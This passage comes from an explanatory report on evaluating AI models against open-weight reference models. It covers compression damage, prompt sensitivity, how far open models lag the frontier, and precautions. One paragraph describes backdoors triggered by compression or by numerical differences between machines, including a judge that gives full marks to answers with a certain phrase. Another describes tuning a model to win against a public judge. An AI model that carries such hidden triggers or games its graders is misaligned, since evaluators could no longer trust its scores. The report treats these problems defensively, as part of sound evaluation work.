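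Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven compressed models from the original weights and got exactly the same scores, so the compression itself had ruined the models, not corrupted files. One of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, went from solving no tasks to solving between 76 and 113 at three levels of compression when the compression method used sample text to decide which rounding errors mattered most.

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and practically any change to the file changes the code. If the hash of an evaluator's copy matches the one the developer published, she has the developer's file, but she still doesn't know whether it works or is safe.

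Malicious changes are harder to find than broken files. Patodiya cites research in which compressing a model triggers malicious behaviour planted in it, including with the file format Ollama uses. Pape and colleagues cite studies in which small numerical differences between machines activate a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. A safety check on the full-precision model, or on another machine, could therefore miss the problem. A judge with a backdoor might grade normally except for giving full marks to any answer that contains a certain phrase.

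A hash catches changes made after publication. Rebuilding a compressed file from the original weights, as Patodiya did, also catches changes made during conversion. Neither check detects poisoned training data, because the developer's original file already contains the bad behaviour. Running test cases on the exact file and software used in the evaluation may reveal that behaviour, but only if a case includes the input that triggers it. The evaluator may also notice something odd by comparing the results with those of an unrelated model.

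### Scores that depend on the prompt

In their audit of fifteen small open models, Karmakar and Chatterjee also measured how much accuracy depends on the prompt. For ten models tuned to follow instructions, they took the difference between the best and worst scores over four ordinary ways of asking the same questions. They left out the prompt that asked for reasoning, which had caused the scoring failure on ARC-Challenge. The table gives the difference in percentage points for seven of the models on three of the five tests. In SST-2, models classify film reviews as positive or negative.

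| Model | SST-2 | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.2 | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 2.8 | 5.4 | 8.4 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 8.4 | 4.6 | 10.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.6 | 37.0 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled 7B | 91.6 | 56.8 | 26.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.6 | 4.8 | 18.8 |

If a target scored 90% on ARC-Challenge with every prompt, its lead over Gemma 3 4B would still vary by 37 points depending on the prompt. Choosing a larger reference wouldn't reliably help, because the correlation between a model's size and its sensitivity to the prompt ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 over the five tests and wasn't statistically significant on any of them. Choosing a model that was steady on another test wouldn't reliably help either, since Mistral 7B was the least sensitive of the ten models on MMLU-Pro but the second most sensitive on SST-2.

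Some of this variation probably doesn't reflect ability. With its worst prompt, the DeepSeek model scored at most 8.4% on SST-2, far below chance, so the scoring program probably couldn't find its answers. Stated confidence had a similar problem. With one prompt, Mistral 7B gave a readable number only 0.2% of the time on SST-2, though it did so much more often with most other prompts.

Small models can also be too close to rank. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested how well 41 open models, with 135 million to 9 billion parameters, could identify what users wanted from their requests. On 500 commands to a voice assistant, none of the differences among the top five models was statistically significant, so an evaluator who took the top scorer as the best small model would have been choosing partly by luck. Easy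 tests were also misleading, as BLOOM-7B scored 91.4% on a test with only seven possible answers but about 21% overall.

### Tuning against a public reference

Anyone can download an open judge and an anchor model's published answers, so a developer can run the evaluator's comparison thousands of times, keep the answers that win, and train on them. If the judge tends to pick longer answers, the new model will learn to write longer answers, and its win rate will rise even if its answers are no more useful.

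Selection alone can make a model look better than the anchor. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, all exactly as good as the anchor, tests each against it on 750 prompts, and publishes only the version that wins most often. If the results are independent, that version would have won about 53.4% of the time on average.

The closest evidence that public comparisons lose value in this way comes from public tests rather than public reference models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares open and closed models on public and private tests. The public tests underestimated the gap by almost a factor of two, as one would expect if developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests. But the post also suggests that private tests may exaggerate the gap. People who run them often rent open models from outside hosts to keep their questions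 secret, and a host that degrades the model would make the gap look wider.

Keeping some prompts private reduces the risk while still letting others download the reference model. An evaluator can also grade a sample of answers with a second, unannounced judge. If the target scores much higher with the public judge than with the private one, its developer may have tuned it to the public judge, though the two judges may simply reward different qualities.

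### How far open models trail the frontier

Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points. The lag varies by task, and was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

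AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. For someone using an open model as the baseline for risk, this narrowing matters more than the average lag across all subjects.

These figures are for the leading open models, which are far too large to fit on one consumer graphics card. The lag for small models must be at least as long and is probably much longer. The lag also grows while a reference model stays in use. A model that is four months behind at release will be 22 months behind after evaluators have used it for 18 months. An old model can still be a useful fixed point for measuring progress, but it is a poor guide to what people can currently download.

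### Precautions

A hash of the weights identifies the file, but a record of what ran should also include the numerical precision, the chat template, and the engine's name and version. Researchers often leave these out. Pape and colleagues surveyed papers that ran language models locally and found that only about 36% of those that released no code named the engine, according to *Inference for Reasoning Models*.

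A reference model's score copied from an old report may come from a different engine, prompt or scoring program. Running the reference and target models on the same questions with the same software removes many of these differences. An engine can affect one model far more than another, so it is also worth repeating part of the test on a second engine.

**References from several families are safer than references from one.** In Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit, both Qwen models were steady on SST-2 and both Gemma models were unsteady on ARC-Challenge, though two models per family is weak evidence. If the target leads three unrelated references by similar margins, the result probably doesn't depend on a fault in one of them, although all three may still share training data or mistakes.

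An evaluator can test the reference model on cases with known answers. Patodiya's screen uses 15 programming tasks that working models solved, and takes about 30 seconds of generation per file. None of the 66 passing files sampled was broken, though up to about 4% of all passing files still could be. If the reference model acts as a judge, the cases could be pairs of answers in which one is plainly better. If it supplies a baseline probability, they could be texts that the evaluator knows were or weren't in its training data.

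An evaluation should report the capability gap between the two models as measured on the task itself, because parameter counts and release dates are poor substitutes. With 500 questions, a score near 65% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, before any effect of the prompt. An evaluator might therefore report that the target scored 78% to 81% over four prompts and the reference 62% to 71%, and give the date, software and margin of error for each.
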